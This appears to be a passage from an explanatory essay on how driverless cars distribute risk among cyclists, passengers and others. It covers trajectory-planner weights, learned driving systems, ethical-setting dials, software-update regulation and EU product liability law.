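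Waymo calculates the figures for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. It leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figures for unreported crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles.

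An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found a similar fall in injuries over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

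These results support the sceptics on one point, that better driving prevents most of the emergencies in which a dilemma could arise. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles amount to about one every 90 million miles, and perhaps none involved a choice between victims. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at Waymo's rate would mean roughly 35,000 serious crashes. If only one in a thousand of those involved a real choice (an invented figure), the software's choice would determine who was hurt about 35 times a year. The calculation is rough, since Waymo's record covers five urban areas with little or no snow and its published comparison excludes motorways.

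Crash rates can't show how often dilemmas occur, because they measure outcomes and not the options the car had. A car that squeezes between a cyclist and a lorry without touching either doesn't add to the crash count, however unfairly it divided the risk. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, and it combines results from successive versions of its software. About half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which fell by only 48%. The totals don't show whether cautious braking by Waymo's cars contributed to this, so we can't tell from them whether the cars shift risk to the drivers behind.

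### Disagreement in everyday driving

The cyclist on the road with a solid double line is a more common problem than any trolley case. Suryana and colleagues put this problem to 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, nearly all based in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers also asked more generally what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, comfort, efficiency and emissions.

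The experts generally put safety first and thought a car could sometimes set traffic law aside. But they disagreed about what safety required. One expected the car to stay behind the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought overtaking would be safer. A third remarked that a car that wasn't allowed to take any risk might never move.

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. A car should always prioritise safety, should obey the law by default, and may depart from it in limited ways to serve other values, such as comfort or efficiency, if safety is fully maintained. These guidelines work when the opposite lane is empty and the driver can see far ahead, but they don't help when a lorry is approaching and every path makes somebody a little less safe.

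Five of the experts also imagined a human driver taking over to pass the cyclist. An autonomous vehicle may have nobody on board who can take over, so their answers don't settle what the car itself should do. The study is therefore better evidence of the reasons specialists consider than of how they would program a driverless car.

D'Amato and colleagues would have the car wait behind the cyclist wherever the law clearly forbids crossing, and would tell a developer who thinks the rule is pointless to raise that with the regulator. Several of Suryana's experts would let the car cross. Engineers can build either policy, but they must choose one before release, because the car may come up behind a cyclist on its first day.

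## What does the car do if nobody has settled the dilemma?

A car that comes up behind a cyclist will do something, even if nobody at the company ever discussed how much risk she should bear. In Foot's trolley case, the driver can leave the trolley on its current track. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that a trajectory planner has no such default, because it actively computes every path, including the one straight ahead. If the designers haven't addressed a dilemma, the car's behaviour comes from things they put in for other reasons, such as weights for comfort and speed, recordings of human driving, or an emergency manoeuvre.

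The obvious emergency manoeuvre is to brake. Earlier software chose from only a few manoeuvres in critical situations and "simply stopped" when the case was unclear, according to *Autonomous driving* (2023), a news release from the Technical University of Munich.

There is a good case for braking, despite the risk to the driver behind. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars in a crash should brake by default and not swerve. Hölzer notes that current systems can't always tell how many people are in front of them, so a car that swerves to spare the larger group may be wrong about which group is larger. A company that chooses braking for this reason has settled the dilemma. But if a company's cars brake only because their emergency routine happens to work that way, nobody there has asked when braking would be the wrong choice.

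### Three ways past a cyclist

Planners that take risk into account usually compare paths by expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. Severity can be scored from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm to a person. If passing a cyclist has a four-in-a-million chance of causing a collision with a severity of 0.65, her expected harm is 2.6 millionths.

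Suppose a planner has found three paths past a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. Path A passes close to the cyclist, path C passes close to the lorry, and path B runs between the two. The lorry driver's risk is small enough to ignore. All figures are invented and are in millionths of expected harm.

| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Worst individual risk | Total, counting the cyclist double |
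|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 0.4 | **3.0** | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | **1.7** | 4.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | **4.0** |

A planner that minimises total harm takes path A. One that minimises the worst risk to any individual takes path B, and one that counts the cyclist's harm double, because she has no vehicle body to protect her, takes path C. Reasonable people could defend any of these rules. Over ten million such manoeuvres, path A would cause harm equivalent to 26 of the most severe injuries for cyclists and 4 for passengers, while path C would cause the equivalent of 5 for cyclists and 30 for passengers.

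A very small change in a weight can also change the car's choice. If harm to the cyclist counts 1.2 times as much as harm to the passenger, the car still takes path A, but at 1.3 times it takes path C. An engineer who made that adjustment to fix an unrelated problem could move most of the danger from the cyclist to the passenger without noticing.

Suppose a team tunes its planner only for comfort and speed, and forbids only paths on which it predicts a collision. Path A needs the least steering, so the car takes it. A planner that minimises total harm would choose the same path, but this is a coincidence, because the team's planner follows no principle about risk. On a narrower road, the close pass might have the highest total harm as well as the highest risk for the cyclist, and the car would still take it if it was the smoothest.

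### A planner that counts everyone's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes such choices explicit. At every step, it generates many possible paths and estimates the expected harm to each road user on each one. It discards paths that are too dangerous if better ones are available, then takes the path with the best overall score.

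A neural network estimates the probability of a collision by predicting where other road users will go. A formula that the researchers fitted to American crash records estimates the severity from speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. Mass makes a large difference. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a closing speed of 30 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the formula puts the cyclist's change of speed at about 28 km/h and the car's at less than 2 km/h. The researchers left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, partly because many legal systems restrict the use of such characteristics.

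The planner then scores how each path distributes risk:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Each J is a cost and each w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

- $J_B$ covers total risk. It is the average expected harm across all road users, so that a crowded street doesn't raise the score by itself.
- $J_E$ covers equality. It is the average difference in expected harm between pairs of road users.
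- $J_M$ covers the worst-off person. It measures the most severe injury that could happen on the path, however unlikely.
- $J_R$ covers responsibility. It reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

Unlike the worst individual risk in the table, the term for the worst-off person ignores probability. A car using that term alone would choose a likely broken arm over a remote chance of death. The researchers reduce this effect with an exponent. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes minimising the largest expected harm as long as everyone else stays below a danger threshold, which is closer to the rule in the table.

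The planner assigns responsibility to a road user who has broken a traffic rule, which it checks by calculating where that person could legally have gone. It always assigns a little to drivers of heavy vehicles because of the danger they bring to the road, and it usually assigns more to a driver who runs into the car in front than to the driver of that car. The car gives less weight to people who bear responsibility, but always gives them some. The researchers hope that this will discourage pedestrians from stepping out just because they know the car will stop. But, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

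The planner also caps the acceptable risk to each person. It may exceed the cap only if every option does. In the example, a cap of 2 millionths would rule out paths A and C and leave path B. A cap of 1 millionth would rule out all three, and the car would stay behind the cyclist. If waiting also exceeded the cap, the planner would ignore comfort and progress and choose by risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner used equal weights, the selfish planner counted only the car's own risk, and the standard planner ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Every group faced less risk with the ethical and selfish planners than with the standard one. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much less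 risk with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risk to the car's occupants rose by a smaller amount.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car, which the researchers attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The other road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

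### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues don't specify the weights or the cap for cars on the road. They think these should come from a social consensus and may differ between countries or even individuals. Their planner can therefore use the values a society agrees on, but a manufacturer that installs it without such an agreement still has to enter some numbers.

Setting equal weights is still a choice that affects which path the car takes. If average risk and equality have the same weight in the example and the other terms have none, the planner takes path B. It would take path A only if average risk had more than twenty times the weight of equality.

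Equal weights can even make everyone worse off. Suppose a fourth path exposes the cyclist and the passenger to a risk of 1.75 millionths each. Both would be safer on path B, where they face 1.7 and 1.5. But the planner chooses the fourth path because it has the lower score, 1.75 compared with 1.8 for path B (an average of 1.6 plus a difference of 0.2). Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and a team that has never heard of the objection could still build the problem into a car.

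According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. They do in the example, where minimising total harm selects path A and equality selects path B. A weighted sum will always produce a path, but that doesn't mean the weights are right.

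Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner assesses a scene only from the car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The planner has the car's intended path, so it may rate the manoeuvre as safe, while the other driver is startled and might swerve. In one of their simulations of merging traffic, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well. When it assumed that they couldn't, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. A design team can also decide by accident how much the car should allow for what other people can see.

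The car's estimate of expected harm also depends on detecting people. The planner's probabilities reflect uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not the chance that the sensors have missed someone. The planner therefore assigns an undetected child an expected harm of zero, whatever weight the designers gave to children or pedestrians. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that engineers can reduce this disadvantage but not always remove it. Engineers can label under-represented groups in the training data, give rare cases more weight and check the results separately for each group. Hölzer thinks policymakers must then decide how much unequal treatment to accept.

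### What a learned driver picks up

Anyone with access to the Munich planner's software can look up its weights, but many newer systems have no separate formula for risk. These systems, which engineers call end-to-end, go directly from camera images to a path or a steering command. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes one that was trained on human driving without hand-written features. It is used in a driver-assistance product, where a human still supervises.

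Most end-to-end systems learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, according to *DriveZero* (2026). In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the software predicts what the human did at each recorded moment, and training reduces its errors. The moral choice therefore comes from the recordings. If the recorded drivers usually left cyclists 80 centimetres of space, the car will tend to do the same, and the network has no weight labelled "cyclist" that someone could inspect or double.

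Imitation gives the car even less guidance in an actual dilemma. *DriveZero* points out that recordings contain few safety-critical moments, and that each shows only what one driver did, though other actions may have been just as good. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, notes that the car's own small errors take it into situations that no human demonstrated, where the errors can build up. So when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car trained this way, the car may extrapolate from ordinary driving and respond in a way nobody has ever seen.

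Engineers can sometimes work out how a car trades one person's risk against another's even when no weight is visible. Inverse reinforcement learning, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes as a form of imitation, infers the rewards that would explain examples of driving. Similarly, if a car that minimises weighted harm chooses path A over path C, it must count the cyclist's harm at less than about 1.24 times the passenger's. But an observer needs many such choices to be confident, and a learned system may not behave as if it had one consistent weight.

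In reinforcement learning, the moral choice depends on the rewards instead of the examples. The software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and learns to repeat those that earn more points. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that this method is less common than imitation, though it helps systems learn to recover from their own mistakes.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used rewards and penalties to train a planner that waits behind a cyclist while dense traffic fills the opposite lane. Under their basic reward, the car gains 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Choosing these numbers looks routine, but it is a moral judgement, because on their own they make driving onto an empty verge as bad as running someone over.

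Li and Okhrin supplemented those points with a separate ethical cost, based on the Munich team's terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off person, and trained the car to keep that cost below a limit. For comparison, they also trained a standard version with only the basic reward, and it tried to overtake the cyclist with an uncomfortably small gap. Across 75 traffic scenes that weren't used in training, the average risk score for other road users was 0.398 with the standard version and 0.071 with the ethical cost and the strictest limit. The car's own risk fell too, from 0.082 to 0.029.

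However, a better reward didn't always produce better driving. Li and Okhrin also tested a simpler version without a memory of earlier moments. At the strictest limit, training it with the ethical cost put others at higher average risk (0.213) than training it with a cost that counted only the car's own risk (0.158). The results varied widely, so the difference may not mean much. Still, a manufacturer can't assume that a car has learned a principle just because it was in the reward.

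Another option is to train the car on people's preferences about its behaviour. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with 200 invented scenes in which braking could not prevent a collision and the car had to stay on course or swerve left or right. The written rule was to minimise casualties. Separately, two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and picked the one they judged more ethical. The software learned mainly from their choices.

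The trained system followed the written rule in 42.5% of the test scenes. In about half the scenes it sacrificed itself, which the two raters had tended to reward. When the researchers removed the human feedback, the system followed the rule much more often. Some of the shortfall may reflect poor learning, because swerving left was the correct answer in half the scenes, and a system that failed to learn it could not have scored above 50%. Two raters also can't represent the public, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. But the experiment shows how a company could write one moral rule in its specification and train a different one into its cars.

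### A supervisor that checks the plan

One proposed remedy is to leave the planner unchanged and add a separate program that checks its planned actions. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) built such a supervisor at Delft University of Technology and describe it in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*. The supervisor draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio has also applied to self-driving cars. One condition of such control is that an automated system responds to the reasons of the people it affects.

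The Delft supervisor scores, from 0 to 1, how well the car's behaviour satisfies each of three people: a road policymaker who wants the car to obey the rules, a cyclist who wants to feel safe and comfortable, and a driver who wants to arrive soon. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays in its lane and falls as it moves across the centre line. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes within eight metres of her or follows her at that distance for more than five seconds. The driver's score falls after the car spends ten seconds within twelve metres of the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search for another path.

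The researchers tested it in a simulation of a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road, where overtaking meant crossing into the opposite lane. Without the supervisor, the car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. By then the driver's score had fallen to zero and the cyclist's had also declined, while the policymaker's stayed high. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The planner then reduced its penalty for crossing the line, and the car overtook the cyclist and returned to its lane. It arrived after 18 seconds, and all three scores recovered to 1.

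An engineer who reads these scores can see why the car changed its plan, which is hard with a learned policy and can be hard with a long cost function. But the supervisor only detects conflicts and, as Suryana and colleagues say, does not resolve them. They leave open how the planner should choose when every path fails someone. They also acknowledge that fixed thresholds don't capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass with a vehicle approaching. If a lorry were coming, the driver's impatience would still trigger a search for a new path, and the planner's ordinary weights would again determine who bore the risk.

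Setting the thresholds involves moral choices. The researchers set them by hand, drawing on studies of drivers and cyclists, and gave everyone the same limit of 0.7, so an impatient driver can trigger a new plan as easily as a frightened cyclist. Overtaking can also set off the supervisor again. A car can hardly pass a cyclist on a narrow road without coming within eight metres of her, and the policymaker's score drops below 0.7 once the car is about 1.8 metres over the centre line. Lowering the threshold would make the car replan less often, but it would also take longer to respond to people's reasons.

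Suryana and colleagues say that their supervisor can check paths from any kind of planner, which would include a learned one. The supervisor would then give the manufacturer a few readable numbers to discuss, test and revise, even if nobody could interpret the network. Responding to an alarm would be harder, because the planner in the simulation found a new path by lowering one penalty in its cost function, and a learned policy may have no such penalty. Its engineers would have to give it another way to generate alternatives, or have the car brake instead.

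## Who can still change the car's behaviour once it is on the road?

The case for settling moral choices before release depends on its fourth premise, that changing a car's design afterwards is slow, costly or resisted. How true this is depends on who wants the change. Suppose a manufacturer's cars pass cyclists too closely. The developer can rewrite the software, and an authority can order a correction or take the cars off the road. The owner may be able to choose a different setting, and a court can make the manufacturer pay for an injury.

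### The developer

The developer has the most direct control, because it can send new software to every connected car without calling any of them into a workshop. Engineers call this an over-the-air update. To make its cars leave cyclists more room, a company would typically:

1. study recordings from the cars to find out why they pass so closely, since the fault could lie in a camera, a prediction or a weight in the cost function;
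2. change that part and build a new version of the software;
3. test the new version in simulation, on recorded drives, on a track and in a few cars with test drivers;
4. check whether the change affects the car's approval, and apply to the authority if it does;
5. send the software to a small group of cars and then to the rest, which install it while parked;
6. watch how the updated cars drive, and go back to the old version if they drive worse.

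Sending the file may take a night. Finding the cause and testing the remedy take much longer, because a change that helps the cyclist can do harm elsewhere. In the earlier example of three paths past a cyclist, the car would take the middle path only if engineers weighted harm to her between about 1.22 and 1.25 times as heavily as harm to the passenger. A slightly larger weight would send the car close to the lorry and raise the passenger's risk to more than seven times its original level. The right range would be different on a wider road, so engineers have to test the new weight in many scenes that drew no complaints.

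Correcting a learned driver is even harder because it has no such weight. Its engineers can add examples of wider passes to the training data and retrain the network, but this may also change how the car behaves at junctions or beside parked cars.

After the release, the company may not know for a long time whether the update worked. Waymo's published record contains only nine crashes that injured cyclists. If an update halved the rate, Waymo would expect four or five over the same distance, and a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. A company therefore has to judge its update by more frequent events, such as passes within a metre of a cyclist, and it can do that only if its cars record them.

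While the engineers work on a fix, the company operating the fleet can quickly restrict its cars to wider roads or lower their top speed. These crude measures temporarily settle the conflict in the cyclist's favour, but they make the service slower or less useful for passengers.

A remote operator can sometimes decide what a car does in a single case. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the operator may not drive the car, but after an emergency stop may ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator can therefore still decide whether a car that has knocked someone down should clear the lane.

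Software can't repair hardware, but it can sometimes make up for the hardware's limits. On a dry road, a car needs about 12 metres to brake from 50 km/h, and no update will shorten that by much, but an update can make the car drive at 40 km/h, from which it needs only about 8 metres. If the cameras miss cyclists at dusk, the company can stop its cars from driving at dusk. Someone who bought the car to get home from work in winter may then feel that the company has taken back part of what it sold.

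Updates also reach only the cars that somebody still supports. A manufacturer may go out of business, stop writing software for an old on-board computer, or lose contact with cars when a mobile network shuts down. Those cars will keep passing cyclists as they did after their last update. The deadline for settling their moral choices is therefore the end of support, which may come many years after release.

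### The authority

A developer can't always send an update as soon as it is ready. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out how manufacturers must manage software updates. They must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those systems have type approval, and whether they asked an authority to approve the change. They must also confirm that the update passed its tests. Vehicle users must be able to find out what the update changes and whether it installed successfully.

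Glama's online copy of *UN Regulation No. 156* counts changes to configuration parameters as updates, so the regulation would cover even a small change to the weight a car gives to a cyclist's harm. A manufacturer also needs a certificate for its update procedures, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check those procedures at any time and withdraw the certificate if they no longer meet the requirements. If the certificate simply expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

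The manufacturer must check whether an update affects the car's approval. An update may affect it if the approval documents need changing, if earlier test results no longer cover the car, or if functions that matter for the approval change. The manufacturer must then extend the approval or get a new one, as Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis explained in a presentation. Zastrow also called for countries to harmonise their laws so that cars already registered could receive such updates.

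Whether a new passing distance needs approval may depend on what the manufacturer wrote down beforehand. On the European Commission's application form, manufacturers give the specifications of the automated driving system in normal and emergency operation. If those specifications include a passing distance, changing it makes the documents out of date. But if the distance emerged from training and was not in the application, an update might change it without anyone outside the company noticing. Writing down a moral requirement therefore slows later changes to it, but also makes them harder to hide.

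The identification number for approved software lets an inspector check which approved version a car is running. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes one reading of the rules that would require such a number for every approval the manufacturer assesses when it updates registered cars, except for systems it does not plan to update. This gives manufacturers another reason to think ahead about which parts of the car they will want to change.

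The European Commission has added Regulation 156 to the requirements for whole-vehicle approval in the EU. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, the rules have also applied since July 2026 to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer sends updates after registration that affect their approved characteristics. EU rules also require the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle to support software updates, so a manufacturer could not get EU approval for driving software that was impossible to change. The law is therefore already based on the assumption that some corrections will come after release.

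The United States has no type approval, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can send updates without prior federal approval. Federal regulators intervene mainly afterwards, through recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect, either on its own initiative or on an authority's order. The remedy can be an over-the-air update, so the cars need not go back to a workshop. Unlike with an ordinary update, the defect becomes public and the manufacturer has a legal duty to correct it. European authorities can also order recalls when they find a serious risk.

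An investigation can take many months if the manufacturer disputes the defect, but suspending a permit can be much faster. In California, a driverless fleet needs a permit to operate, and the state can suspend the permit immediately if it thinks the cars endanger the public, even if it doesn't know which part of the software is at fault. European Commission rules let member states regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so a country can restrict a fleet without reopening its type approval. Suspending privately owned cars is a harder decision because it could leave thousands of people without transport.

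Authorities can use these powers only if they know about the problem, and for that they depend largely on in-service monitoring. They also need a legal ground, which is clearer when a car is dangerous than when it distributes risk unfairly. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a human-driven vehicle. Under that definition alone, an authority would have no reason to object to a fleet that was much safer than human drivers overall but put most of the remaining risk on cyclists.

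### The owner

Moral choices can also stay open after release if the person in the car makes them. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with three settings for unavoidable crashes. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. Egoistic mode does the reverse, and impartial mode counts all lives equally and minimises deaths. A parent could turn the dial towards egoism before putting a child in the car.

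Their case for the knob is mainly legal. Suppose a car can stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill the person inside. A human driver who stays on course can plead necessity, because it was the only way to save his own life. A programmer who made the same choice in advance would not be in danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would let him choose many deaths over one. With a knob, the passenger makes the choice and may be able to plead necessity as a driver would, though he might still have to pay compensation.

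The defence of necessity might fail for a passenger who chose the car's setting in advance. Contissa and colleagues say the defence usually requires a present danger, and nobody is in danger when a passenger sets a dial in the garage. They also argue that a passenger can't claim to have merely let a death happen, because he chose the setting beforehand. A court could refuse him the necessity defence for the same reason.

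Real crashes involve uncertainty, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. A passenger who sets it to $x$ gives his own life a weight of $x$ and another person's life a weight of $1-x$. If swerving endangers the passenger and going straight endangers a pedestrian, the car compares

$$x \times P(\text{passenger dies}) \quad\text{with}\quad (1-x) \times P(\text{pedestrian dies})$$

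and takes the option with the lower score. At a setting of 0.6, suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The scores are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the second score would be 0.28, and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

At a more extreme setting, where the passenger values his life 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare him a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues think that each legal system would have to limit how selfish a setting can be, and that insurers should charge more for selfish ones. They also accept Lin's argument in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014) that a manufacturer would be liable for offering an illegal setting.

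Even with a knob, the developer would keep much of the moral choice, because it would set the default and the limits and decide how the car weighs harm. In one of their examples, going straight has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, since that gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. A car that follows Leben's rule of protecting the worst-placed person swerves, since the highest risk anyone faces is then 60% instead of 90%. Turning the knob has no effect here because the passenger is safe either way.

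A continuous dial can also give the owner less control than it appears to. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, every setting above 0.45 would make the car pass close to the cyclist, and every setting below about 0.44 would make it pass close to the lorry. Someone who moved the dial from 0.9 to 0.5 might feel more considerate, but the car would still pass close to the cyclist, who has no dial of her own. Driverless taxis raise another problem, because either the company sets the dial for everyone or each passenger sets it for a ten-minute trip.

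Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would make everyone less safe, including the people who chose them. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example, in which three people share two cars and each person is equally likely to be in either. Suppose one person is alone, the other two are together, and the occupants of one car must die. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies, so each person's risk of dying is a third. If both cars protect their own passengers, an average of 1.5 people die, so each person's risk is a half.

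People would still have a reason to choose the selfish setting. Gogoll and Müller illustrate this with a traveller called Johanna. If we add the assumption that chance decides which car controls the outcome, her risk of dying in such a dilemma is:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects her own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

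If Johanna alone is selfish, for example, she dies only when she is travelling by herself and the other car has control, so her risk is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The selfish setting lowers her risk whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, each person faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* uses the same model to study what people want driverless cars to do. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state has to impose one setting on all cars. According to Bracanović in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they summarise this setting as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

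The game leaves out people who are not in a car. A cyclist gains nothing from selfish settings, so she has even more reason than Johanna to want the state to restrict them. But she might not like the rule that Gogoll and Müller propose, because in the lorry example the path with the least total harm passes closest to her.

The main objection to a mandatory setting is that it might discourage people from using driverless cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* surveyed people in Britain and Japan and found that fewer said they would buy a driverless car with a mandatory setting, whatever the setting was, than one with no setting specified. The paper suggests that letting people choose may therefore save more lives, at least at first.

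A rough calculation shows how strong this reply could be. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 serious crashes over some distance and driverless cars would have 50, in line with Waymo's record, and that one in a thousand of the driverless crashes involves a real choice between victims, the invented figure from earlier. If a mandatory setting puts off one buyer in a hundred, the people who keep driving themselves will have about 9.5 more serious crashes than they would have had in driverless cars. The better setting could improve the outcome of only 0.05 crashes.

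For unavoidable crashes, then, even a small effect on sales would outweigh the benefit of the best setting. The reply is weaker for everyday driving, where the setting would matter every time a car passed a cyclist. It also relies on what people say they would buy. The Japanese results cast doubt on the prisoner's dilemma, since most respondents preferred cars that put pedestrians first, and people willing to take that risk don't need the state to stop them from choosing selfish settings.

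Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. A selfish setting treats other people merely as a means of saving the passenger, and a state that orders cars to sacrifice the few also treats those few merely as a means. Bracanović compares a mandatory setting to an imaginary lottery in which doctors kill healthy people for their organs. The lottery might save lives, but everyone would live in fear of being chosen. Bracanović would therefore give cars no rule for choosing one life over another, but that leaves the outcome to the car's other weights or its training data.

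A government could introduce a mandatory setting after the cars are released. It could allow personal settings while people get used to the cars, study how people use those settings, and then require every manufacturer to send out one common setting as an update. The manufacturers would only have to build cars that could accept the update.

### The courts

When a car injures someone, a court may have to judge a choice that engineers made years earlier. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. An injured cyclist might show that the engineers had seen thousands of close passes in their data and done nothing. In a product defect claim, the court judges the car itself, and the company can lose even if it was careful. Many American courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the injury.

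When every design puts someone at risk, the person injured could point to another design that would have been safer for them. The cyclist's lawyers could point to the path near the lorry, which would have cut her risk from 2.6 to 0.5 millionths. If the company had chosen that path, an injured passenger could point to the path near the cyclist, which would have cut his risk from 3 to 0.4 millionths. Each court would have only one injured person before it, so the company could lose both cases and still not know which path to program.

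Court rulings also come slowly. Someone has to be hurt first, and the case may take years, by which time the cars may be running much newer software. Many claims end in a settlement, which leaves other developers with no ruling to follow. A ruling that 80 centimetres was too close doesn't settle whether 1.2 metres is enough. Damages give the company a reason to change its software but don't force it to, and it may prefer to pay. Courts in different countries, and in different American states, also apply different rules.

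European law is about to become clearer on how long a manufacturer remains responsible. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Cars sold earlier generally stay under the 1985 directive.

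Under the new directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. This affects a defence that manufacturers normally have, that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose it if the defect comes from something within their control, such as:

- software, including an update;
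- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

So if an update makes the cars pass cyclists too closely, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the cars were safe when it sold them. The same is true if the cars become unsafe because the manufacturer failed to send a necessary update. The preamble explains that second rule mainly in terms of cybersecurity, but the article covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". Courts will have to decide whether that includes a new passing distance.

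The directive also changes the date that a court uses to judge the car. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, the court takes into account when that control ended. A car sold in 2027 that hits a cyclist in 2031 may therefore have to meet the expectations of 2031. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but they have to show this for the period in which they controlled the product, so evidence of danger from the first years of driving counts against them.

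EU law clearly recognises that a manufacturer's control can continue after release. Lawmakers tied responsibility to the power to send updates, so a company that can correct its cars has a financial reason to do so. According to the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, so a company can't excuse a close pass by saying that its network learned it.

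The directive should also make it easier for victims to prove a defect. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, so an injured cyclist would not have to explain how a neural network chose the car's path. Courts can also find a car defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which could help when thousands of cars share a fault. The Commission will publish appeal judgments in a database, which may make rulings more consistent over time.

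Manufacturers also have some protection. A court cannot find a car defective merely because a better version appeared later, so a company can improve its passing distance without admitting that the old one was wrong. It can also avoid liability by proving that the defect resulted from complying with the law. If a legislature prescribed exactly how cars must divide risk between cyclists and passengers, a manufacturer that obeyed would have a defence against claims from either group. Even companies that usually dislike regulation may therefore welcome a precise rule here.

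The directive does not give anyone the power to demand a fix. It states that it does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates, so a company may leave its software alone and risk being sued. An owner who carelessly fails to install a safety update and is then injured may receive less compensation, or none.

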